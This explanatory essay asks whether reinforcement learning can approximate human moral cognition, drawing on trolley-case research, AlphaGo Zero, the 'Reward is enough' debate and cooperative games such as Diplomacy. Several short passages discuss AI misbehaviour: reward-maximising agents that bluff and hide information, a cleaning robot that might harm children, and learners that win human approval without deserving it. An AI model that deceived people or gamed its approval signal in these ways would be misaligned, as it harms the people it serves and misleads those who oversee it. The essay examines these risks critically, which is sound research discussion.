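# Can reinforcement learning approximate human moral cognition?

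## What is being asked, and the basic concepts

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. The term refers both to a family of algorithms in computer science and to a theory that uses those algorithms to explain how animals and people learn. Moral cognition is the set of mental processes behind moral judgments, moral choices and beliefs about other people's character. Psychologists have used reinforcement learning to explain parts of moral cognition, and computer scientists have tried to find rewards that lead artificial agents to act morally. Both groups face the question of whether a system that learns from reward can approximate human moral thinking, or whether human morality has too many interacting parts for that.

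The question is about how people actually reason about fairness, duty and blame. Burr and Keeling, in *Building machines that learn and think about morality*, distinguish this from the reasoning that a correct ethical theory would require and from reasoning that weighs everyone's interests impartially. A faithful copy of human moral cognition would therefore include its oddities, such as our readiness to help someone suffering nearby but not someone on the other side of the world.

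The sceptical argument runs as follows:

1. Human moral cognition depends on several systems that interact, among them emotion, empathy and the understanding of other minds.
2. Reinforcement learning has succeeded mainly where the goal is simple, such as winning a game.
3. So systems that learn from reward will not reproduce human moral cognition.

The first premise has good support. Buon, Seara-Cardoso and Viding (2016), in *Why (and how) should we study the interplay between emotional arousal*, describe a Mr Blue on a swing who hits a Mr Red. In their model, an onlooker who sees Mr Red's pain automatically feels bad and attaches that feeling to Mr Blue as the cause. The onlooker also works out what Mr Blue intended. If Mr Blue had his back turned and only wanted to swing, the two evaluations conflict, and the onlooker has to hold back the first reaction to excuse him. The judgment therefore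 draws on emotional arousal, a grasp of intentions, and inhibition. *Cross Fertilizing Empathy from Brain to Machine as a Value Alignment Strategy* (2023) goes further and argues that moral decisions require empathy, so a moral machine would need it too. That may not follow, because something else could do in a machine what empathy does in people.

There is some direct evidence for the second premise from moral tasks. Rosen, Singh, Gelo and colleagues built MoralityGym (2026), a set of 98 trolley-style ethical dilemmas in which an agent must act. They tested methods from "safe" reinforcement learning, which aims to keep agents within limits while they pursue reward, and found key limitations. This counts against those methods, but it doesn't show whether a better reward or a better learner would succeed.

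Even if both premises are true, the conclusion also requires a reason why learning from reward could not produce a capacity with many parts. Opponents think no such reason exists, because the brain learns from reward. If they are right, the complexity of moral cognition shows only that the reward function (the rule that says how much reward each situation or action yields) and the learner must both be complex. The essay *Computational anatomy of human values* (2023) treats human values as an existence proof that a generally intelligent agent can follow a moral code to some degree. In *Passing the Moral Turing Test*, the philosopher Julia Haas argues that the principles of reinforcement learning can help explain human moral cognition, and that this explanation can then guide the design of artificial systems. The "reward is enough" hypothesis makes the stronger claim that pursuing reward suffices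 for every ability we associate with intelligence.

This reply is also incomplete, because the fact that the brain learns from reward does not show that it acquires morality only that way. The brain also starts with an anatomy that no programmer has matched. In an interview for TechTalks' *Will artificial intelligence have a conscience?* (2020), the neurophilosopher Patricia Churchland called the reward system "absolutely crucial" for animals. But she had no data to show that an intelligent network must mimic the brain's reward circuits, so each side can cite part of what she said.

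### What would count as approximating it

"Approximate" can mean at least three things. A system might predict people's moral judgments, behave as people do when something is at stake, or work by the same mechanism. Someone who denies that reward learning can approximate moral cognition usually means the mechanism, while someone who affirms it often points to predictions or behaviour, so the two can end up arguing about different claims.

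Jiang and colleagues built a system called Delphi to answer ethical questions as ordinary people would. According to *Discerning What Matters* (2025), Delphi models common ethical intuitions effectively but lacks the competence that ethical reasoning requires. The paper compares it to a program that perfectly predicts how people answer mathematical questions. Such a program would reproduce the common belief that division always makes numbers smaller, and nobody would say that it understood division.

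A model that copies human moral cognition should make the mistakes people make, but it should make them for the same reasons. Testing it on new cases can help show whether it does. Albrecht and colleagues found in 2022 that language models with "superhuman" scores on ethics datasets also made basic moral errors that people rarely make. Rewording a case without changing its moral content could reverse the models' verdicts. The models predicted the test-set answers well, but the process that produced their answers was not much like the one in people.

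The same behaviour can also come from different mechanisms. An agent may help others because their welfare matters to it or because helping happens to benefit it. Reinecke, Kunesch and colleagues (2023), at Google DeepMind and Yale, propose distinguishing these motives by making helping require more sacrifice, since morally motivated behaviour should persist. Their test works on both people and machines. The mechanism is harder to identify in language models because they have so much human moral talk to imitate. *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the facsimile problem, in which a model may imitate moral reasoning without any real understanding.

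### How learning from reward works

A learner is always in some *state*, which is its situation as far as it can tell that situation from others. It takes an *action*, receives a *reward* (a number, which may be negative) and lands in a new state. Its *policy* is its rule for choosing an action in each state. A *value* is its estimate of the total future reward that follows from a state or an action. *Action, Outcome, and Value* (Cushman, 2013) gives the example of an agent on a grid that can step north, south, east or west. It loses a little on every step and gains a lot at one square. The agent has no directions to that square, but as it explores, it builds up values that it can eventually follow there.

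The central calculation is short. Lockwood, van den Bos and Dreher (2025), in *Moral Learning and Decision-Making Across the Lifespan*, give it in this form, for the case where only the immediate reward counts:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α[r − Q(s,a)]

Q(s,a) is the value of action *a* in state *s*, and *r* is the reward the learner has just received. The term in brackets is the prediction error, the outcome received minus the outcome expected. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets the fraction of that error added to the old value. In Cushman's illustration, a learner expects 1.3, gets 2.0, and raises its estimate to 1.5, so α is a little under 0.3.

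Take a child at nursery who sees another child holding a toy. The child can grab it or ask for it. Grabbing has worked well in the past and has a value of 2; asking has a value of 1. A teacher now starts to scold every grab, and the scolding outweighs the fun of the toy, so that the reward comes to −4. With α at 0.5, the value of grabbing changes like this:

| Scolded grab | Value before | Prediction error | Value after |
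|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −6 | −1 |
| 2 | −1 | −3 | −2.5 |
| 3 | −2.5 | −1.5 | −3.25 |

After one scolding, the child values grabbing less than asking. A child who always took the higher-valued action would ask from then on. The later rows assume that this child grabs again, because learners must occasionally retry a lower-valued action to find out whether anything has changed. The error halves at each step and the value of grabbing approaches −4, where the child fully expects the scolding and learning stops.

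When an action leads to a reward only later, the learner adds to *r* the value it currently assigns to the best action in the next state, usually discounted slightly. This spreads value backwards from a reward to the steps that led to it.

Brains appear to do something similar. Cushman reviews recordings from macaque midbrain neurons that release dopamine, a chemical messenger. The monkeys received juice after a visual cue. At first the neurons fired when the juice arrived. After training, they fired at the cue instead, and no longer responded to the juice if the cue predicted it perfectly. This is the pattern expected of a prediction error once value has spread back to the cue. Brain imaging suggests that the same happens in people, and the pattern holds for social rewards such as facial expressions and approval for giving to charity. This is decent evidence that the mechanism operates in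 social life, but it is far from showing that the mechanism produces moral judgment.

The child in the table is a *model-free* learner, which stores a value for each action based on past results without representing why the action led to them. After three scoldings, the child has stored only the number −3.25, with no information about the teacher or the other child's tears. A *model-based* learner chooses by predicting the consequences of actions with a learned model of the world. A model-based child would predict that grabbing will bring the teacher over, and could change its plan as soon as the teacher left the room, whereas the model-free child would need new trials. Planning this way takes more computation, because the possible futures multiply with every step ahead. People seem to use both methods, and Cushman and Crockett (2013, *Models of morality*) both connect them with the conflict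 in moral dilemmas between judging an action in itself and judging it by its results.

### Reward functions and learned values

The model-based child can foresee the consequences of grabbing the toy, but still grabs it as soon as the teacher is out of sight, because none of its rewards depend on how the other child feels. Suppose the child also finds the sound of crying unpleasant, with a reward of −5, while the toy is worth 2. Grabbing the toy then gives a total reward of −3, even when no teacher is there to scold.

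A reinforcement learner starts with a reward function and uses it to learn values from experience. Evolution supplies this function to an animal, and a programmer supplies it to a machine. As Cushman points out, a reward function maps events onto internal feelings of pleasure and displeasure, and it can attach them to outcomes (food in the belly) or to actions (shovelling food into the mouth). So when an adult recoils from hitting someone, the recoil may be a value learned through years of punishment, or hitting may have been unpleasant to that person from the start.

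The two can look identical until circumstances change. Let the scoldings stop, so that a grab brings only the fun of the toy, a reward of 2. The value of grabbing climbs from −3.25 to −0.63, then 0.69, then 1.34, and after three unpunished grabs it has overtaken asking. For the child who dislikes the crying, the value of grabbing settles towards −3, well below asking. (A child who never tries grabbing again will keep the learned aversion indefinitely, which is one reason why behaviour alone can be a poor guide to motive.)

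Much of the dispute depends on this distinction. Sceptics tend to think of the reward functions that engineers write, such as a game score, and reasonably doubt that morality could grow out of them. Their opponents point to mammals. On Churchland's account, as TechTalks reports it, evolution extended feelings of pleasure and pain from the animal's own survival to the care of offspring and then to wider attachments. A reward function that includes these social feelings is a much more promising starting point for morality.

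But there must be a limit to how much we can enrich the reward function, or the question becomes trivial. One could define a reward of 1 for whatever a decent person would do and 0 for anything else. A learner might do very well on it, but the reward function would already contain all the moral cognition. The opposing argument is interesting only if the reward function is much simpler than the capacity learned from it.

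### Judging, choosing and understanding others

*Modeling Morality in 3‐D* (Yu, Siegel and Crockett, 2018) divides moral cognition into moral choice, moral judgment and moral inference. A moral choice is a decision that affects the welfare of others, like the child's decision to grab. A moral judgment is an evaluation of an act as right or wrong, together with the blame or praise that follows, like the teacher's view of the grab. A moral inference is a conclusion about someone's character based on what they do. For example, the teacher may decide that the child is selfish, or just tired.

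Researchers have mostly studied moral choices, judgments, and inferences with different methods. To study choices, they ask people to trade money for themselves against painful electric shocks to someone else. For judgments they use hypothetical dilemmas, and for inferences they use descriptions of good and bad deeds. Success at one need not carry over to another, so a machine that makes good moral judgments may still make bad choices. This happens in people too. Hypocrites condemn acts they go on to commit, and Yu and colleagues cite reports that criminal psychopaths make normal moral judgments despite their crimes.

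Moral cognition draws on two capacities. *Affective empathy* is feeling something in response to another's feeling, as distinct from only knowing what the other feels. *Theory of mind* is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others. Lockwood and colleagues define empathy more broadly, to include understanding another's feelings as well as sharing them, and this usage is common enough to cause confusion.

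Theory of mind may contribute to a learner's reward as well as to its model of the world. Assigning affective empathy to reward and theory of mind to the world model works for the crying child, but less well when Mr Blue swings at Mr Red and misses. The onlooker feels something bad even though nobody is hurt and there is no distress to share. Buon and colleagues attribute this feeling to the onlooker representing the harm that Mr Blue meant to do.

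## What reinforcement learning needed to succeed in games

The best-known success of reinforcement learning is in Go, a board game in which two players take turns placing stones to surround territory. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by the company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one. AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves of human experts, then improved by playing against itself. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games, which makes it a better test of what learning from reward can do alone.

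### How AlphaGo Zero learned

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe a program that combines a neural network with a search. The network takes a board position and produces a probability for each possible move, along with a value between −1 and 1 that estimates who will win. The search uses the network to look ahead. The two improve each other in a loop:

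1. The network starts with random settings, so its first moves and values are worthless.
2. In each position, the program runs 1,600 simulations of how the game might continue. A simulation favours moves that have led to good positions so far, with a bonus for moves that the network thinks likely but the search has rarely tried. When it reaches a new position, the network estimates the value of that position, and the program averages the estimate into the value of every move on the way there.
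3. The program counts how often the simulations tried each move, and prefers the moves they tried most.
4. When the game ends, the winner gets a reward of +1 and the loser −1. There is no other reward.
5. Training adjusts the network so that its move probabilities come closer to the counts from the search, and its values come closer to the actual result.
6. The improved network guides the search in the next games.

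Training reduces the following quantity (plus a small penalty that keeps the network's settings from growing too large):

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a)

Here *z* is the result of the game and *v* is the value the network gave the position. For each move *a*, π(a) is the share of simulations that tried it and p(a) is the network's probability. If the network gave a move a probability of 0.1 but the search spent 800 of its 1,600 simulations on it, training pushes the probability up towards 0.5. If the network valued the position at 0.6 and the player went on to lose, the squared error is (−1 − 0.6)² = 2.56, and training pulls the value down. The difference z − v is a prediction error like the scolded child's, except that it is known only at the end of the game.

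The loop works because the search chooses better moves than the network does alone, which gives the network better moves to copy. Silver and colleagues rated the final network at 3,055 without search and 5,185 with it, on a scale where a 200-point gap means the stronger player wins about 75% of the time. Much of AlphaGo Zero's strength therefore comes from model-based planning.

After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) then introduced AlphaZero, a more general version trained separately on Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess). AlphaZero lost none of its 100 games against Stockfish, a champion chess program. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) credits it as the first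 program to show that one design could be both general and strong.

But AlphaGo Zero did not play like a person. Its designers trained a second network of the same design to predict human experts' moves. That network predicted human moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, yet AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day of training. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered standard corner sequences, then came to favor variations that no professional had known. It also learned late about "ladders", a kind of capture that human beginners learn early. These differences don't matter if the aim is to win, but they would be a serious fault in a model of human moral cognition.

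Go offered four conditions that made this kind of learning possible:

- *An exact score.* The program could always tell who had won. Even this took some arranging, because the scoring rules people use don't give a definite result if a game stops before the players have settled their boundaries. The designers trained the program with a stricter set of rules.
- *A perfect simulator.* The program had the complete rules of Go, so it could work out exactly what position would follow from any sequence of moves.
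- *Unlimited trials.* A lost game cost only computing time. To play 4.9 million games in an 80-year life, a person would have to finish nearly 170 a day.
- *An opponent it could model as a copy of itself.* Go is a two-player zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. In such games, as Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) explain in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, well-designed self-play converges on a strategy that, if the game is balanced, does not lose on average against anyone. AlphaGo Zero never needed to know how people play. DeepMind (2017) could say that it learned from "the strongest player in the world: AlphaGo itself".

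### Is reward enough?

Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) hypothesise in *Reward is enough* that intelligence and all its associated abilities serve the maximisation of reward. In Go, their example, earlier researchers had treated openings, tactics and endgames as separate problems with separate objectives, and had great trouble combining the solutions. AlphaZero was trained only to win, and learned all these skills as a unified whole. Its success shows that a capacity with many interacting parts need not be out of reach for a learner with one reward.

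"Reward Is Enough" extends its argument to social intelligence, the ability to understand other agents and deal with them effectively. For any one learner, other people are part of the environment, and a learner that can anticipate and influence them will usually collect more reward. The paper therefore argues that maximising reward in an environment that contains people will produce social intelligence, including bluffing and hiding information when these increase reward.

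The hypothesis is bolder than the truism that we can produce any behaviour by rewarding exactly that behaviour. Silver and colleagues expect abilities to emerge from simple rewards in rich environments, and they think the choice of reward hardly matters. Even an agent rewarded for collecting round pebbles might have to learn about tides and persuade people to help. But this makes the hypothesis less useful for morality than it first appears. The pebble collector would need to understand people very well, but would have no reason to care what happened to them once it no longer needed their help. If almost any reward leads to social intelligence, then finding it in an agent is weak evidence of moral concern.

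Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, criticizes another of their examples, a kitchen robot whose reward is cleanliness. They expect the robot to learn, among other things, how to encourage children to make less mess. Glukhov points out that it could also destroy the utensils, the pets and the children to keep the kitchen clean forever. Someone must tell the robot beforehand what it must not do, because it can hardly learn "thou shalt not kill" by trial and error.

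A defender can reply that people don't learn it that way either. Silver and colleagues accept that some knowledge has to be innate: a newborn gazelle must run from a lion before it has had a chance to learn. A model-based robot could also foresee a death without causing one. Like the child with the toy, though, it would hold back only if its reward function counted the harm. Glukhov is right that a reward for cleanliness is not enough to produce decent behaviour, but this leaves open whether a better reward would be.

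Glukhov's argument about norms is harder to answer. Breaking a rule often pays, so a pure reward maximiser should break it, and yet human societies are full of rules that people keep. People also stay committed to friendships and marriages when the rewards seem to have run out. The best reply is that a learner maximises total future reward, which includes the cost of a bad reputation, and that a learned aversion to cheating can outlast the punishments that produced it. This explains much rule-keeping, though it is less convincing for someone who keeps a promise to the dying when nobody will ever find out. A defender can add that keeping promises is rewarding in itself, but then some of the morality is already in the reward function. (Glukhov also doubts that a single number can carry several conflicting goals, which is a separate problem.)

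Roitblat, in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence*, argues that the hypothesis is circular because it defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, measures success by reward, and then explains intelligence by the pursuit of reward. He compares this to the doctor in Molière who explains that opium causes sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power. The criticism is fair for some of the paper's examples, where any clever behaviour by a squirrel counts as support. But it doesn't apply to Go, because a program rewarded only for winning might not have discovered openings and tactics.

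Roitblat also objects that reward selects among options but cannot create them. A mouse thrown into a cave does not learn to fly and use sonar like a bat. AlphaZero's designers likewise gave it the rules, the search tree and self-play, so throwing the board on the floor was never an option. A learner can combine simple actions into strategies that nobody supplied, as AlphaGo Zero did with its new corner sequences, but its designers had already reduced Go to a form in which such combinations were easy to search. Nobody has done this for moral life. McGill University lecture slides based on the 2021 paper, and also called *Reward is Enough*, suggest that "Interaction + Goals are enough" might be a better title. The slides concede that most environments used in reinforcement learning research are not rich enough to test the idea.

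### Games that depend on human conventions

Diplomacy tests whether self-play still works when players need each other. Seven players command armies and fleets on a map of Europe, and each tries to control a majority of its 34 supply centres. They write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time. One player's unit can support another's attack, but only if the two orders match exactly. Only one player can win outright, but winning is almost impossible without cooperating. In the "no-press" version the players cannot talk, so they have to signal their intentions through their moves.

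In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent called DORA entirely by self-play. DORA beat top human players in a two-player version of Diplomacy, with an average score of 78%. For the seven-player game, they placed one agent among six copies of another, where equally good agents would each score about 14.3%. SearchBot is an earlier agent that learned from human games.

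| Lone player | Six other players | Lone player's score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA, first training run | DORA, second training run | 7.5% |
| DORA, second training run | DORA, first training run | 3.2% |

DORA beat SearchBot decisively when most of the players were DORA agents, but did slightly worse than average as the only one among SearchBots. It also did badly among DORA agents from a different training run. These poor results more likely came from each run settling on its own way of cooperating than from DORA being a weak player. SearchBot would not have done so poorly against a weak player.

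Game theorists call a set of strategies an equilibrium if no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. Suppose two allies must each choose to attack in the north or the south, and both get 1 if they choose the same place and 0 if they don't. Both going north is an equilibrium, and so is both going south. Suppose an agent learns by playing with a copy of itself, and both start by going north 60% of the time. Going north earns an average of 0.6 and going south 0.4, so the agent learns to go north more often. Its copy does the same, which makes going north even more valuable, until both always go north. If they had started at 40%, they would have ended up always going south. If people always go south, an agent that learned to go north gets nothing when it plays with them, even though it maximised its reward in training.

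More computing power does not solve this problem, because the reward contains no information about which equilibrium people use. Bakhtin and colleagues give language as the clearest case, since agents that learned to communicate from scratch would almost certainly not arrive at English.

In the same 2022 paper they tried to keep self-play close to human play. They first trained a policy τ to imitate the moves in a collection of human games. Each simulated player then tried to maximise

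u(π) − λ D(π, τ)

where u(π) is the expected reward from policy π, and D(π, τ) measures how far that policy departs from the human one. A large λ makes a player imitate people, while a small λ lets it pursue reward more freely. The agent, Diplodocus, learned among simulated players with different values of λ, and played with a low one itself. In effect, it expected others to behave roughly like people while it looked for better moves.

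Bakhtin and colleagues tested Diplodocus in a 200-game tournament with 62 people. Each game had one agent and six humans, who did not know which player was the agent. One version had an average score of 27% and ranked first among the 43 participants who played at least five games. DORA averaged 13% and ranked 32nd. The margins of error were too wide to show that Diplodocus was better than the best humans, but it clearly outplayed DORA. Three experts judged the games without knowing which agent was which, and all three chose a version of Diplodocus as the agent they would most like to cooperate with.

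Starting agents from human play and then training them on reward was not enough, because they drifted from human moves as training went on. This is a concern for any attempt to copy human moral habits into a learner and then improve it with a simple reward.

Later in 2022, the agent Cicero played the full game of Diplomacy, in which players negotiate in ordinary language. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022) describes how it combined a language model with planning and reinforcement learning, and inferred other players' beliefs and intentions from what they wrote. Over 40 games in an anonymous online league, it scored more than double the human average and ranked in the top 10% of players who played more than one game. A system that included reinforcement learning could therefore cooperate with people through conversation, but it had learned the language and much of the etiquette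 from people.

Fully cooperative games gave similar results. In Hanabi, players see everyone's cards except their own and must exchange hints. *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) paired learning agents from separate training runs and found that they scored barely above zero. According to *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021), people still preferred agents with hand-written rules as teammates, even though learning agents had become stronger players. The best rule-based agent averaged 15 points with human partners, compared with 17 for pairs of humans on one online platform.

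In Overcooked, two players share a kitchen and earn rewards for serving soup. Carroll and colleagues found in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019) that self-play agents did very well with copies of themselves and much worse with a model of a human player. The pattern was the same but weaker with real people. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a game in which onion soup is the quickest way to score, but the human partner dislikes onions and starts a tomato soup. An agent that has only learned to make onion soup spoils the plan. This problem is more than a mismatch of conventions, because the agent's reward doesn't include what its partner wants.

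Researchers have since prepared agents for unfamiliar partners by training them with many different partners. In one Overcooked kitchen, an agent from *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) scored higher than the 3.25 that people averaged with an expert human partner, although the difference was only just statistically significant. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) varied both the partners and the kitchens, and its agent did better than those from earlier methods when 73 people played with each of them. An agent that can adapt to its partner may therefore not need to learn the human convention in advance. However, moral life has far more conventions to cover than a kitchen does.

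### Which conditions morality lacks

By 2026 reinforcement learning no longer worked mainly in games. Developers say they also use it to train language models in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check a formal proof or test a program by running it. As in Go, the score is exact and each trial takes few resources, but these tasks need no opponent. They also show that the goal need not be simple in the ordinary sense, since a hard theorem is difficult to prove but a formal proof of it is easy to check. The sceptic's second premise would be more accurate as the claim that reinforcement learning has succeeded mainly where success is easy to verify.

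There is no perfect simulator for morality, because predicting what will follow from a lie requires predicting how particular people will react to it. Researchers can build approximate simulators by training models to imitate people, as they did for Diplomacy, but the accuracy of these models matters. Carroll and colleagues found that a planning program benefited from taking its human partner into account only when it had an exact model of that partner, which a moral learner would not have for anyone it met.

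Trials are also limited, since a person can't betray thousands of friends to learn the consequences. Simulated people could provide more trials, but a learner would pick up any errors in the simulation. Children learn from far fewer trials than AlphaGo Zero, partly because adults explain things to them and they can watch what happens to others. A reinforcement learner can use such information too, so the lack of unlimited trials is more of a problem for AlphaGo Zero's way of learning than for learning from reward in general.

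Self-play is the condition that transfers worst to moral life, which is not zero-sum and allows many workable ways to share food or settle a debt. Agents that learned only from each other might develop a stable morality that no human would recognise. Children, however, grow up among people who already have conventions, and Silver and colleagues can say that their hypothesis always concerned such a learner. The Diplomacy tournament gives them some support. One agent, which learned to maximise its reward against players that imitated humans, averaged 23%, well above DORA and not far below Diplodocus. Reward can therefore teach an agent to fit in with human conventions if it trains with people or good imitations of them. But the agent follows those conventions because doing so earns reward, and it would have the same reason to exploit them if that earned more.

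The most serious difference is that moral behavior has no exact score, and people disagree about many cases even when they know all the facts. Developers can use human approval as a score, as they do when they train language models on people's preferences, but a learner may then find ways to win approval without deserving it. It helps that the aim is only to reproduce human moral cognition, since we can measure what people judge and do. Humans also learn morality without an exact score, so they must rely partly on reward signals that the brain generates itself, such as a child's discomfort at hearing another child cry.

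## Learning the value of actions and of outcomes

A child who dislikes the sound of crying may come to dislike grabbing toys in itself, as a model-free learner would, or may avoid grabbing only when they expect it to make someone cry, as a model-based learner would. Cushman (2013) proposed that people learn in both ways, and that moral dilemmas arise when the value assigned to an action and the value of its expected outcome favour different choices.

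### The trolley cases

Cushman developed the theory around two stories that philosophers have debated for decades. In both, a runaway trolley is about to kill five workers. In the *switch* case, a bystander can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In the *push* case, the bystander can stop it only by pushing a large man off a footbridge into its path. Most people would divert the trolley and most would not push the man, although both acts kill one person and save five.

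In 2001 the psychologist Joshua Greene and his colleagues explained the difference as a conflict between emotion and reason. They proposed that the thought of pushing someone triggers a quick negative emotion, while people use slower reasoning to compare the number of lives at stake. There is good evidence for two processes of some kind. In push-like cases, a distracting task slows people down when they decide to sacrifice the one person. Damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC), a frontal brain region that helps combine feelings and outcomes into a value for choice, makes people more likely to approve of pushing. May, Workman and colleagues report in *The Neuroscience of Moral Judgment* that people become less willing to sacrifice the one when researchers raise their levels of serotonin, a chemical messenger.

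Cushman accepts that there are two processes but rejects the labels. Someone can know that five deaths are more than one and still not care, so the process that favours saving the five must involve feeling too. The alarm must also process some information to distinguish a push from the turn of a switch. The early evidence for the labels was also weaker than it seemed. According to May and colleagues, the reaction-time results depended on just a few of about 60 dilemmas, and researchers have since written dilemmas in which saving more lives is the intuitive answer.

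In Cushman's version, one process attaches value directly to actions and the other chooses actions by the value of their expected outcomes. Experiments on rats show the difference. Researchers train a hungry rat to press a lever for food, feed it elsewhere until it is full, and then return it to the lever. In some conditions the rat still presses the lever, because training has given pressing a value of its own that doesn't fall when the rat loses interest in food. In other conditions the rat stops, as it would if it were choosing by the expected outcome.

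Most people bring a similar stored value to the push case, because nearly every violent push they have given, suffered or seen in a film ended in pain for the victim or punishment for the culprit. They have no such history with switches. In model-based thinking, people compare one death with five in both the push and switch cases, so the two processes conflict only over the push.

Some invented numbers show how this could produce opposite verdicts. Count each death as −1, give pushing a stored value of −6, and let a person weight the two kinds of value equally:

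| Option | Model-based value | Model-free value | Combined value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push the man | −1 | −6 | −3.5 |
| Turn the switch | −1 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Do nothing | −5 | 0 | −2.5 |

This person turns the switch but does not push. Someone who gave the model-based values 70% of the weight would push, because pushing would then score −2.5 and doing nothing −3.5. (How the brain might set the weights is a separate problem.)

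The zero value for doing nothing is part of the theory. People generally think it is worse to poison someone than to withhold an antidote. Cushman suggests this is because model-free learning mostly assigns values to the available actions and not to doing nothing, so fully condemning an omission requires model-based thinking. Consistent with this, a 2012 brain-imaging study found that stronger condemnation of harmful omissions was associated with more activity in regions that support deliberate control, while condemnation of harmful actions was not.

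The theory also makes the odd prediction that pushing a man to his death with one's hands should seem worse than doing it with one's buttocks, because people rarely do harm in the second way. If bodily force were all that mattered, the two should seem equally bad.

### Disliking an action that does no harm

Cushman and three colleagues tested for action values directly in 2012. They asked people to perform pretend violence, such as firing a heavy replica gun at the experimenter's face or taking a hammer to the experimenter's "leg", which they knew was a plastic pipe inside the trousers. The participants' blood vessels narrowed, a sign of aversion, and did so more than when people watched the same acts or made similar movements that did not resemble harm.

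Nobody expected anyone to get hurt. People who only watched responded no more than people who made the harmless movements, although they should have responded more if the reaction came from imagining an injury. This is strong evidence that people can dislike an action apart from its outcome.

The finding is weaker evidence that the participants learned this dislike from reward and punishment, because they were mainly Harvard students who had presumably never shot anyone. Cushman suggests that they learned it from films and from what other people told them. This is plausible, since people who only watch someone else receive a shock after a signal, or only hear about it, start to sweat at the signal themselves.

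A second set of studies linked this dislike to moral judgment. Miller, Hannikainen and Cushman asked people how upset they would feel about stabbing a fellow actor with a stage knife, which looks violent but harms nobody, and about seeing a footballer break a leg, a real injury they didn't cause. People who were more upset by the first kind of event were much more likely to condemn sacrificing one person to save five, even when they answered the questionnaires two years apart. Being upset by the second kind predicted their judgments weakly or not at all. The dilemmas were about other people's conduct, so we may judge what others do partly by how it would feel to do it ourselves. These are correlations, though, and a general discomfort with breaking rules could explain some of them.

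Crockett's model, published in the same year as Cushman's, adds a third, *Pavlovian* system, which responds reflexively to rewards and punishments. Pavlov's dogs salivated at a signal for food whether or not salivating helped them get it. Pavlovian reactions such as salivating or drawing back are inborn, and learning mainly affects what triggers them, whereas a model-free learner can come to favour any action that has led to reward.

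A Pavlovian system could also explain the pretend-harm results. The participants may have recoiled by reflex from hammering something that looked like a shin, without having stored a negative value for hammering people. Cushman acknowledges a similar problem with incest. Many people condemn consensual sex between adult siblings even when they accept that it harms nobody, as if they assign a negative value to the act itself. But this aversion seems to depend partly on an evolved mechanism that identifies kin by whether they lived together in early childhood. So evidence that people value actions in themselves does not show that they learned those values by reinforcement.

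### Learning to spare a stranger

To find out whether model-free learning is involved, researchers need to watch people learn. The standard method is the two-step task. *Model-free decision making is prioritized when learning to avoid harming others* (Lockwood, Klein-Flügge et al., 2020) adapted the task so that the outcomes were painful electric shocks.

A participant first chooses between two pictures, A and B. Picture A leads to a blue zone about 70% of the time and to a yellow zone the other 30%, while B does the reverse. In either zone, the participant chooses between two more pictures and then finds out whether the choice leads to a shock. The chance of a shock from each of these later pictures drifts over time, so the participant has to keep learning.

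Suppose someone chooses A, lands in the yellow zone by the rare route, and earns a shock. A model-free learner registers that choosing A ended in a shock. The value of A falls, and the learner becomes more likely to switch to B. A model-based learner registers that the yellow zone is dangerous. Since B usually leads there, the better plan is to stay with A. If this learner now puts the risk of a shock at 60% in the yellow zone and 40% in the blue one, the calculation is:

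Risk after A = 0.7 × 40% + 0.3 × 60% = 46%

Risk after B = 0.3 × 40% + 0.7 × 60% = 54%

If there had been no shock in the yellow zone, the model-free learner would have stayed with A and the model-based learner would have moved towards B. Both learners do the same thing after a common transition, so only their choices after rare transitions distinguish them.

Lockwood and colleagues analysed 9,792 choices by 36 people. In half of the trials the shocks were for the participant, and in the other half they were for a stranger, to whom the participant had only waved from the other side of a door, wearing gloves to hide their identity. Participants were told that at the end they and the stranger would each receive a tenth of the shocks they had earned, at an intensity that each had rated as equally painful.

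People used both methods. To measure the balance, the researchers fitted a model with a weight ω:

value = ω × model-based value + (1 − ω) × model-free value

The parameter ω is 0 for a purely model-free learner and 1 for a purely model-based one. It averaged 0.55 when people were protecting themselves and 0.45 when they were protecting the stranger.

The difference is modest. In the rare-shock example, if value is the chance of avoiding a shock, the model-based values are 0.54 for A and 0.46 for B. If the model-free values are the reverse, A scores 0.504 and B 0.496 when ω is 0.55, and the scores swap when ω is 0.45. The average person would therefore lean slightly towards staying after earning a shock for themselves, and slightly towards switching after earning one for a stranger. The standardised effect size was 0.40, so roughly two people in three would show a difference in this direction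 if the differences followed a bell curve. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.06 to 0.74.

People were more likely to switch after earning a shock for the stranger than after earning one for themselves, and no less consistent after avoiding one. They were also more model-free when learning for the stranger, but no less model-based. This suggests that they were not just paying less attention when the shocks were not their own. Lockwood and colleagues think the brain may prioritize quick, automatic avoidance of actions that hurt others, though they accept that they have not ruled out other explanations, such as people making less mental effort on a stranger's behalf. Activity in the ventral striatum, a region deep in the brain that is involved in learning from reward, tracked prediction errors about equally for both recipients. So at least some of the brain processes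 that people use to protect themselves also operate when they learn to protect someone else.

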